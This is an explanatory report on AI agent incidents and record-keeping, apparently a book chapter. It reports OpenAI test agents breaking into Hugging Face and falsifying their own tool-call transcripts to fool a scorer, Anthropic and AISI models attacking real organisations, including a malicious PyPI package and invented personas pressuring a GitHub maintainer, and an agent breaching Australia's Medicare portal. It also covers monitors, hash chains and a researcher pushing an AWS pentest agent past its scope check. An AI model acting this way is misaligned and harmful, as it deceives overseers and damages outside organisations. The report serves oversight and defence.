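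The 17,613 recorded actions are almost certainly not all that the agents took. They average about 25 for each of the 700 agents, which is very few for agents that could run for days. Some agents may have contributed only messages, but others reached Hugging Face by routes that bypassed the sandbox. OpenAI dates the first code that agents ran on the sandbox to 08:30 on 9 July, six hours after Hugging Face's first recorded action. Hugging Face also counted submissions to the sandbox, which may explain the earlier entries.

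Fortune (2026) reports that most of the recorded actions failed, but that together they led the agents to a way in. A log of only successful actions would therefore have omitted much of the path. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that every destructive request the agent sent to a cloud provider had a "dry run" option switched on, which simulates an action without performing it. This is a good reason to record the arguments of each call, since a log of operation names alone would have listed these requests as attempts to destroy something.

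Carreira's observation applies only to destructive cloud requests. OpenAI's report shows that the agents made other changes, such as editing a private code repository and starting programs with broad privileges inside Hugging Face's systems.

### Why hosted models refused to read the logs

At 30 seconds per action, a person would need about 147 hours, or more than three working weeks, to review all 17,600 actions. Hugging Face instead gave the log to language models, which reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

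Hugging Face first sent the log to leading commercial models through their providers' APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Punto Informatico's *Hugging Face* names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator trying to understand them from an attacker trying to use them. OpenAI had switched off such filters for its own agents in the test.

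Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran the model on its own machines, so it didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Hugging Face recommends that other companies choose and test such a model before they need it, but says it isn't arguing against safety filters on hosted models. Providers could exempt known security teams from these filters to prevent the refusals, but a company might still not want to send live passwords to an outside provider during a break-in.

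GLM-5.2 also helped decipher most of the material the agents had encrypted. Hugging Face could not read the rest, so perhaps nobody outside OpenAI knows what some of the recorded actions contained.

### The METR and Redwood review

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its own records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but had free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, but they say that, apart from the redactions they mention, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

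They worked mainly from a copy of the message board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning.

The reviewers' findings changed as they received more transcripts. OpenAI first provided about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit it supplied 1,196 that contained the address of the message board, including some from the first set. The reviewers had first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but the larger set showed that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others, Wijk and colleagues explain. An investigator who receives only the transcripts that look suspicious can easily misunderstand how a group of agents was organised.

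The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the reviewers that it couldn't reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. The reviewers estimated the times themselves and warn of small errors. A harness can easily record the time as it writes each entry, but working out the times afterwards for 1,300 transcripts from agents that worked in parallel took substantial research.

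Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Some gaps arose when a container (the isolated environment where an agent works) restarted, and some transcripts ended too early. To measure how much was missing, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the activity on the board. With a sample of 100, these figures are uncertain by several percentage points. The method is reconciliation, as with the 200 and 212 cloud requests, but here it also estimates how complete the transcripts are.

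### The cost of reading the transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. At a low estimate of one million tokens each, the whole set would contain roughly a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all.

The reviewers therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these agents often delegated parts of the work to other agents. The reviewers estimate that they used about $400,000 of API credits in six days, or about $300 per transcript, although some of that money paid for reading the message board.

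The results were not very reliable. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that the reviewers didn't notice for some time, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The reviewers think a capable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

Another reason for caution was that about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewers saw no sign that their analysis agents were lying, but Wijk and colleagues write that they might not have noticed. A second model from another developer could have read a sample of the same transcripts. It would probably have made mistakes too, but mistakes are easier to find when two models make different ones. Every claim from an analysis agent should also cite exact lines in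 the transcript, so that a person can check it without reading the rest.

The same caution applies to Hugging Face's reconstruction, because GLM-5.2 did much of that analysis. But Hugging Face could compare many of the results with its own platform's logs.

### What the agents wanted at Hugging Face

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the solutions to the test. OpenAI gives a similar explanation. The review concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

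Hugging Face could see that the agents opened five datasets that appeared to relate to the test, which fits both explanations, but the reviewers could read what the agents wrote before they acted. By then the agents already had a way to produce the answers the test expected. They didn't use it because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. So more answers would have been of little use to them, while information about the scorer would have been valuable. As far as the reviewers know, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were worried about.

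Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, and error-prone agents selected many of the passages that the reviewers read. But the assignments the agents gave each other on the message board follow the same pattern. Some of the 700 agents may still have been looking for solutions.

### Falsified tool calls in 7% of transcripts

The agents' belief about the scorer gave them a reason to tamper with their own records. In at least 20% of the transcripts, agents showed a clear interest in doing so. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent made the transcript show something other than what had happened. For example, one transcript contains a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

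The reviewers found only small, easily spotted experiments like this one, although they also searched for larger and subtler cases. The 7% figure is a minimum because a well-made falsification would be harder to find. Some agents also tried to remove earlier entries. The reviewers saw no attempt succeed, but they can't rule out that one did.

The damage was limited because an agent's transcript still showed the steps it took to prepare a falsification, and because the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even though they tried to disguise their tool calls. In their reasoning, they often wrote openly that they were trying to fool the scorer.

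OpenAI's own statement sounds more reassuring. The company acknowledges that the models tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts. Both claims could be true if the graders and monitors read a separate log that the agents' changes did not affect. That log should then contain the commands that actually ran, and OpenAI could confirm this by comparing it with the 96 transcripts. Alternatively, OpenAI may be making only the weaker claim that the changes did not affect any grade or alert. If the graders and monitors read the same transcripts as the reviewers, the statement is wrong at least for the small tests. The reviewers could not comment on the statement in their own report because they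 did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

### Hash chains

Engineers have long had ways to show that nobody has changed a log since it was written. Most use a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte value. The same text always produces the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that share one.

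A hash chain includes the previous hash in the calculation of each new one:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)

Here r_i is the i-th record, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function, and || joins two values end to end. The first record uses an agreed starting value, h_0. Every hash therefore depends on all the records before it. Git's commit identifiers work in much the same way.

SHA-256 is too laborious to calculate by hand, so the following example uses a toy formula that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the record, and keeps the last three digits. The starting hash is 1. An agent runs four clean-up commands, and each record is the number of files deleted. Later, somebody changes the second record from 480 to 4 to hide a large deletion.

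| Entry | Files deleted | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 480, changed to 4 | 613 | 137 |
| 3 | 3 | 294 | 962 |
| 4 | 25 | 083 | 759 |

The original hash of entry 2 is 7 × 19 + 480 = 613. After the edit, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 19 + 4 = 137 and sees that the stored 613 is wrong. If the forger replaces 613 with 137, the stored hash of entry 3 no longer matches the recalculated one. To hide the edit, the forger has to recalculate every later hash as well. The log then looks consistent again, but its last hash is 759 instead of 083.

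Only someone who kept a copy of 083 can notice this. The log's owner therefore has to anchor the log, which means regularly sending the latest hash to a place the forger can't change, such as another company's server.

The toy formula is easy to cheat. A forger who also changed entry 3 from 3 files to 335 would get 7 × 137 + 335 = 1,294, whose last three digits are still 294, so all later hashes would still match. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find a replacement record like that.

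### Merkle trees

Proving a single entry in a hash chain is inconvenient. To check entry 5,000 of 17,600 against the last hash, the verifier needs the hash before that entry and all 12,600 entries after it. In the Hugging Face case, many of those entries would have contained passwords.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The logging software hashes each record separately, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and continues until one value is left, called the root. For four records the tree looks like this:

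```
              root
            /      \
         h12        h34
        /   \      /   \
      h1     h2  h3     h4
```

To prove that record 3 is in the log, its owner provides the record and two hashes, h4 and h12. The other party hashes the record to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, then combines h12 with h34 and compares the result with the root. If even one character of the record is different, the result won't match.

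Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. Fourteen levels are enough for 16,384 records and fifteen for 32,768, so a proof for one entry among 17,600 needs at most 15 hashes, or 480 bytes. If Hugging Face had anchored such a root during the attack, it could later have shown OpenAI one entry and proved that it was in the log when the root was anchored, without revealing the other entries. Hugging Face would have needed to add a random value to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, OpenAI could have guessed a short neighbouring record and checked the guess against its hash.

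At 1 KB per entry, 17,600 entries come to about 18 MB, which an ordinary laptop can hash in well under a second. The hashes take up about half a megabyte. Waiting for an outside server to confirm each entry would take longer, perhaps a few hundredths of a second each time, but a model usually takes seconds to produce its next tool call. In the July investigations, reading the records took more work than hashing them would have.

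### What a valid chain can't show

An entry can be false when the harness first writes it, as the output "SPOOFTEST" was. A hash chain would have protected that false entry from later changes. To detect a false entry, an investigator needs a second record that the agent could not influence, such as the target-side log or a process log that the operating system sends to another machine.

The log can also omit an action. If a container restarts before the harness stores an entry, the next entry links to the last stored one, and the chain is still valid. A harness can write numbered entries before destructive calls. If it wrote them before every call and stored them on another machine, they would reveal some of these gaps. An action that never passed through the harness gets no number, so only reconciliation can find it.

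Entries written since the last anchoring have no protection from someone who controls the log. Suppose a company anchors its log once an hour and an intruder takes control of the log 50 minutes after an anchoring. The intruder can delete or rewrite the entries from those 50 minutes and calculate new hashes. This would affect about 136 actions at the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, and about 267 at the pace of 11 July. Anchoring once a minute would reduce the number to between three and five.

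These limits mattered in July. A hash chain would have detected none of the faults that the reviewers found in OpenAI's transcripts, which were false entries and gaps. A chain on the Modal sandbox would not have helped Hugging Face much either, because the agents had administrator rights there and could have recalculated it.

A chain would have helped with two remaining doubts. The reviewers could not rule out that an agent had deleted earlier entries. They also had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts it gave them were unredacted, although they noticed nothing that contradicted this. If OpenAI had anchored its transcripts with an outside party while the agents were running, the reviewers could have checked both points themselves.

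### OpenAI's new monitoring

OpenAI has responded to the incident mainly by working to review the records sooner. It now makes more use of models that monitor other models' reasoning and tool calls during training and testing, and aims to cover every task in which a model has access to tools. These monitors check for signs of cheating, deception, data theft and attempts to get around security. OpenAI is also adding sensors on individual machines and traps that raise an alert when an agent touches them.

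OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour who can stop the experiment. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody responds.

OpenAI claims that if this system had been running in July, it would have paged the company's security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. They had reached the internet and set up their new message board on 8 July, more than two days before the first disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data early on 11 July.

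OpenAI does not say which activity would have triggered the page, or how many false alarms the system would have raised among tens of thousands of agents whose task was to hack. It also improved its methods for finding this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened. The monitors depend on the models continuing to write down their intentions, which a future model might not do.

Paging staff on 9 July might not have stopped the attack. Staff had received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued or resumed within days. The new rule addresses this more directly than the monitor does, because it requires staff to pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. On 27 June, they only had to decide whether stopping was necessary.

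Even with the rule, if notification takes 30 minutes and the decision another 30, agents working at the pace of 11 July would carry out about 320 actions before anyone stopped them.

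## Security tests that reached outside organisations

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system that its owner has ordered. The tester looks for weaknesses and exploits some to prove they are real, so that the owner can fix them. Several companies now sell agents that do this work. AI developers also test how well their own models can hack, usually against simulated targets. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of this kind when they broke into Hugging Face.

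AWS Security Agent is one of the commercial products. According to AWS, the customer gives it web addresses, login details, source code and documentation. The agent first works through a fixed set of tasks for each type of weakness. AWS says it then uses its findings to plan further attacks, such as combining several small weaknesses, and passes the tasks to specialised agents.

Most countries have laws against breaking into a computer without permission, so a test is lawful only for the systems and the period that the owner has agreed to, even if the tester means well. Services Australia is the agency that runs Australia's Medicare websites. Its policy, *Report a cyber security system risk*, invites the public to report weaknesses but tells people not to test for them.

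### Telling a test from an attack

The staff of the target see only a series of strange requests. To decide whether these belong to a test, they need a record with five items, shown here for an invented online bookshop:

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Authorisation | Signed by the bookshop's head of IT on 5 October 2026 |
| Target list | shop.harbour.example and nothing else |
| Time window | 12 October, 01:00 to 05:00 UTC |
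| Source addresses | 203.0.113.20 and 203.0.113.21 |
| Requests | One entry for each, with time, source, target, content and reply |

The first four items have to exist before the test starts, and both sides need a copy. During the night the bookshop's own servers log these four requests:

| Time | From | To | In the tester's log? | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 01:12 | 203.0.113.20 | shop | Yes | Part of the test |
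| 01:14 | 203.0.113.20 | payroll | Yes | The agent has left its scope |
| 01:20 | 198.51.100.7 | shop | No | Somebody else, possibly a real attacker |
| 01:31 | 203.0.113.21 | shop | No | A program on the tester's machine bypassed the harness |

Without the source addresses, the staff might dismiss the third request as part of the test they were expecting. They can identify the fourth only because the tester logged every request, not just those that found a weakness.

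### Scope in a commercial scanner

AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing* explains that the agent tests a web domain only after the customer has proved they own it. The customer can do this by adding a text entry to the domain's DNS settings (DNS translates names into network addresses) or by putting a page with a secret code on the web server. A third method is for private networks.

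With the first two methods, proof for `example.com` also covers `billing.example.com` and every other sub-domain. But the server behind a sub-domain may belong to an outside supplier, such as a payment company, so the agent could attack a machine that the customer doesn't own. The customer also doesn't have to verify other domains that the application uses. A careful customer would list these servers and domains in the authorisation and ask their owners for permission.

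The ownership check can also fail. IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) reports that a researcher defeated the check and got the agent to test websites outside its authorised scope. IANS's advisers recommend enforcing scope outside the model, which a harness or firewall could do.

AWS's *Enable penetration test* lists logging to CloudWatch, AWS's log service, as an optional setting. *AWS Security Agent のペネトレーションテスト実行ログを CloudWatch Logs で確認してみた* (いわさ, 2026) describes a test against Juice Shop, a practice website with deliberate security weaknesses. The CloudWatch log contained the agent's reasoning and the full text of the code it had written, which is more than the product's own log page showed. Logging the code is not the same as logging each request, since a short script can send thousands of them.

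AWS (2026) announced in March that customers can also download a PDF with the scope, methods, tasks and findings. They can filter the findings by risk and by the agent's confidence. A report that contains only the serious findings is useful to whoever makes the repairs, but it would be little help to an outside company that asks what hit its server at a particular time.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

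After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own security tests for runs in which its Claude models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six of the 141,006 runs reviewed.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's network. Irregular, an outside testing firm, supplied the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also did not limit where Claude could look for the secret, so Claude had no target list to check an address against.

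In four runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company instead, and got credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

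The transcripts include the models' written reasoning, which is useful despite its limits. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable if this were the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines showed a date in 2026. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real and continued anyway.

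Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It says that when a model knew a system was real and kept going, the model believed the system was part of the exercise. But it describes such reasoning in only two of the four Opus runs. The transcripts of the other two would show whether the explanation fits them. Anthropic promised to publish the PyPI transcript but held back the rest to protect the affected organisations. It was discussing an independent review with METR.

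Anthropic began the review on 23 July, had identified all three cases by the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package, but Anthropic apparently learned of the package only from its own transcripts.

The earliest incidents date from April, so they went unnoticed for roughly 12 to 16 weeks. Anthropic doesn't date the cases individually. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) places them between April and July, so the most recent may have been days or weeks old when found. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. Unless it happened after the July review, that review either missed it or did not cover the run.

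### 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered a similar problem within days. Its *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

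Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, in 10 of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to pressure one maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

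These percentages would be a bad guide to ordinary deployment. A customer's agent is rarely told to hack anything, and it normally runs with the developer's filters on. AISI had also set up some of the tasks wrongly, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. These errors can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had all the necessary instructions. But nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI writes that it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

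The runs weren't independent of each other either. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort. The zero for the other five models is weak evidence, since each had about nine runs on average. A model with a 10% chance of misbehaving in each run would still have a 39% chance of nine clean runs (0.9^9).

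Anthropic's figure is far lower, at six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but it measures something different. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, among all the runs where Claude *could* have reached the internet, while AISI counted attempts, and all its agents had internet access.

AISI discovered the activity early partly by luck. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff received an alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. The first unsanctioned actions had happened at most about three days earlier. But the alert came from general network monitoring, and nobody was watching the test itself. If the agent hadn't used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, it might have continued for longer.

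Tor also makes the list of source addresses useless, because the requests reach the target from an address the tester never announced. GitHub's pages are not a reliable record of this case either, because the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when people questioned the code, and AISI and GitHub later removed what the agents had left behind. Anyone who wants to know what the maintainer originally saw must now rely on AISI's transcripts and whatever GitHub kept internally.

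Willison found the attacks unsurprising, given that AISI had combined open internet access with disabled filters. AISI already limited network access in its other evaluations and is now adding such limits to its cyber ranges. On 4 August, the day AISI's findings became public, a second testing organisation reported similar cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

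### The Medicare portal

The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government website in June was working on a research question, not a security test, and nobody had authorised it to probe anything. During training and evaluation, OpenAI had asked the agent, an experimental model, about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model should have answered from published statistics, according to the company's statement as relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

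The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service's server without a password. It copied internal files and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it reached patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament. The times below are in eastern Australian time, in which the agent got in on 19 June (18 June UTC).

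| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June, 4 to 5 am | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials have been informed |
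| 24 September | The government announces the breach |

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August. Services Australia reported the matter to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*.

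Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". Despite the wait, the email of 10 September was inaccurate. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement, as relayed by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

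OpenAI's review also identified activity at three other agencies. At Victoria's health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI considers it unclear how much of this information should have been accessible. A complete log of the requests wouldn't resolve that, because it depends on what the department meant to allow.

The law is unsettled too. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. In the same article, police say only that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent such acts, since a company can argue that it didn't know what its model would do.

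### Missing, unread or undisclosed?

The three organisations took very different amounts of time to discover what their agents had done, and to tell those affected:

| Case | Action to discovery | Discovery to notification | How the organisation found out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, earliest incidents | About 12 to 16 weeks | 3 days | Review of old transcripts |
| AISI | Up to about 3 days | Within about a week, for GitHub | Network alert |
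| OpenAI, Medicare | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | Review of old runs |

These delays cover only cases that somebody eventually found, so they probably understate the problem. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents with its agents, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025. A breach from that month found in October 2026 would have gone unnoticed for about 11 months.

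The delay on the testers' side had little to do with missing records. Anthropic took a day to find what had been in its transcripts since April, and it concedes that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. OpenAI also had records of the Medicare run before anyone there looked for the breach.

Less is known about what the targets logged. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, report that the Australian investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the access. Services Australia may have had no useful log, or one that nobody read. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

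OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents. A scope record can make such a search much cheaper. In Anthropic's tests, the list of permitted internet addresses was empty, so a simple program could have raised an alert at the first outside connection without reading the transcript. The same rule would not have worked for the Medicare agent, which had to visit unfamiliar websites to do its job. A monitor for that kind of agent has to look for other signs, such as a refusal followed by commands sent to a server.

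Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI's new real-time monitoring enabled the company to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. By comparison, the Medicare notification took 83 days. The faster alert is only one case, and the account is OpenAI's own.

Slow disclosure is a separate fault, and it accounts for at least 29 of those 83 days. In another case, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, although unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. Better logging would not have made OpenAI disclose the incident sooner.

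In November 2026 Australia's government accepted the recommendations of its review and announced that AI companies will have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that a new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The government has not decided how long companies will have to report. If the period starts when a company discovers a breach, the rule would not address the weeks before discovery, and it could give a company a reason not to look hard for breaches. The planned protection from penalties for companies that report promptly should reduce that risk, but a duty to monitor the runs would address it more directly.

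## Knight Capital and the record of orders in financial markets

In the security cases, the organisations took from a few days to several months to discover what their agents had done. At Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened on 1 August 2012, but the firm still lost more than $460 million.

The cause was a fixed program, not a language model. Programs like this have traded at high speed for much longer than AI agents have, so financial regulators have had more time to decide what a trader must record.

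*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

### The server that kept the old code

Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, took orders from Knight's other systems and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange started a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had changed SMARS so that its customers could take part.

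The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Orders that needed the new function carried a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that Knight had previously used to switch on Power Peg. Reusing the flag would have been safe if every server had received the new code.

SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

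When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent orders to the market without stopping. The SEC gives these figures:

| Measure | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Customer orders that Power Peg processed | 212 |
| Executions (completed trades) | More than 4 million, in 154 stocks |
| Shares traded | More than 397 million |
| Duration | About 45 minutes |
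| Shares Knight had bought and didn't want | About $3.5 billion, in 80 stocks |
| Shares Knight had sold without owning them | About $3.15 billion, in 74 stocks |
| Final loss | More than $460 million |

Each customer order led to about 19,000 executions on average. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so other investors got better or worse prices than they would have otherwise.

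Knight's engineers looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they took the normal first step of undoing the latest change, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made the problem worse, because new orders still carried the flag and those servers started Power Peg too. A list of the code version on each server would have shown them that one server differed from the other seven.

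### Child orders that nobody counted

A large order can move the price if it reaches the market all at once, and one venue may not have enough shares to fill it. A program such as SMARS therefore splits the customer's order, called the parent order, into smaller child orders. It has to stop sending them once the parent order is complete.

Power Peg originally detected when a parent order was complete by counting the shares executed for it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS's code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, Power Peg could not detect completed parent orders. Another part of Knight's systems registered on 1 August that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass this information to SMARS.

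An invented example shows how a record can expose the error. Customer A wants to buy 300 shares of a company, and customer B wants to buy 500 of the same shares. The router sends child orders for 100 shares each, and the exchange fills each one immediately.

| Child order | Shares bought | Parent order | Total for that parent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | A | 100 of 300 |
| 2 | 100 | B | 100 of 500 |
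| 3 | 100 | A | 200 of 300 |
| 4 | 100 | A | 300 of 300 |
| 5 | 100 | A | **400 of 300** |
| 6 | 100 | A | **500 of 300** |

Without the last two columns, nothing would look wrong, because the router has bought 600 shares, fewer than the 800 the customers ordered, and each child order is ordinary by itself. A reader can tell that child order 5 should not exist only from the parent's number, which works much like a trace identifier.

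The router can run the same check before it sends anything:

shares bought + shares in open child orders + shares in the new child order ≤ shares in the parent order

For child order 5, the left side is 300 + 0 + 100 = 400, which is more than 300, so the router should refuse to send it. The sum has to include open orders because an exchange takes time to report a purchase, and a fast router could send several unnecessary orders in the meantime. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but the SEC found that these limits did not count open orders.

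Checks on individual orders would have caught very little. Knight's executions averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on order size would have let most of them through. Knight had a price limit, but it didn't apply to pre-market customer orders for the opening auction, which included the 212 orders. The SEC concluded that Knight needed a control on the output of SMARS, such as a comparison of the orders entering and leaving the program.

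Knight's systems did part of this comparison, but only after each trade. When they couldn't match an execution to the unfilled part of a parent order, they put the resulting shares in a holding account called the 33 Account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. If the unwanted positions had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million within the first second.

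The senior staff who noticed the growing positions were monitoring the 33 Account with a program called PMON. PMON didn't send alerts or display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several other sources, so the staff could not quickly trace the new ones. Their records contained the total but not the parent order or the server behind each position.

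### Why 97 emails did not help

Knight had a warning about an hour and a half before the market opened. When SMARS processed some customers' orders for early trading at about 8:01, an internal system began automatically emailing a group of staff. The emails mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by the 9:30 open.

Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The emails also referred to Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. To understand one, an employee would have had to know what Power Peg was and realise that it should no longer have been on any server.

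Nobody used the emails after 9:30 either, when they might have helped most. An engineer who saw the name Power Peg might have suspected the old code and so kept the new code on the other seven servers.

According to the SEC, Knight could have prevented the failure by monitoring these emails. This is plausible if somebody would have understood the message in time, but a firm rule requiring staff to stop would have been more reliable. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity unless they can show that a serious alert is false. A similar rule at Knight would have kept SMARS out of the market until someone had explained the error. Better storage would not have helped, since Knight had evidently kept the emails and the SEC could count them afterwards.

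### Order records and algorithm identifiers in the EU

The EU regulates trading mainly through a directive, MiFID II, and a companion regulation, MiFIR. Investment firms and trading venues must keep data on orders for five years, including orders cancelled before any trade took place. Firms that use high-frequency trading, in which programs send very large numbers of orders at great speed, must keep records of their orders in time sequence.

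The EU's records also identify the person or algorithm within the firm that was responsible for a trade. One field is for whoever or whatever made the investment decision, and another is for whoever or whatever controlled the execution. The firm identifies an algorithm by a code of its own choosing, which must be unique to a particular set of program code or trading strategy. In 2024 ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, consulted on changes to the format of these records, so details of the fields may change.

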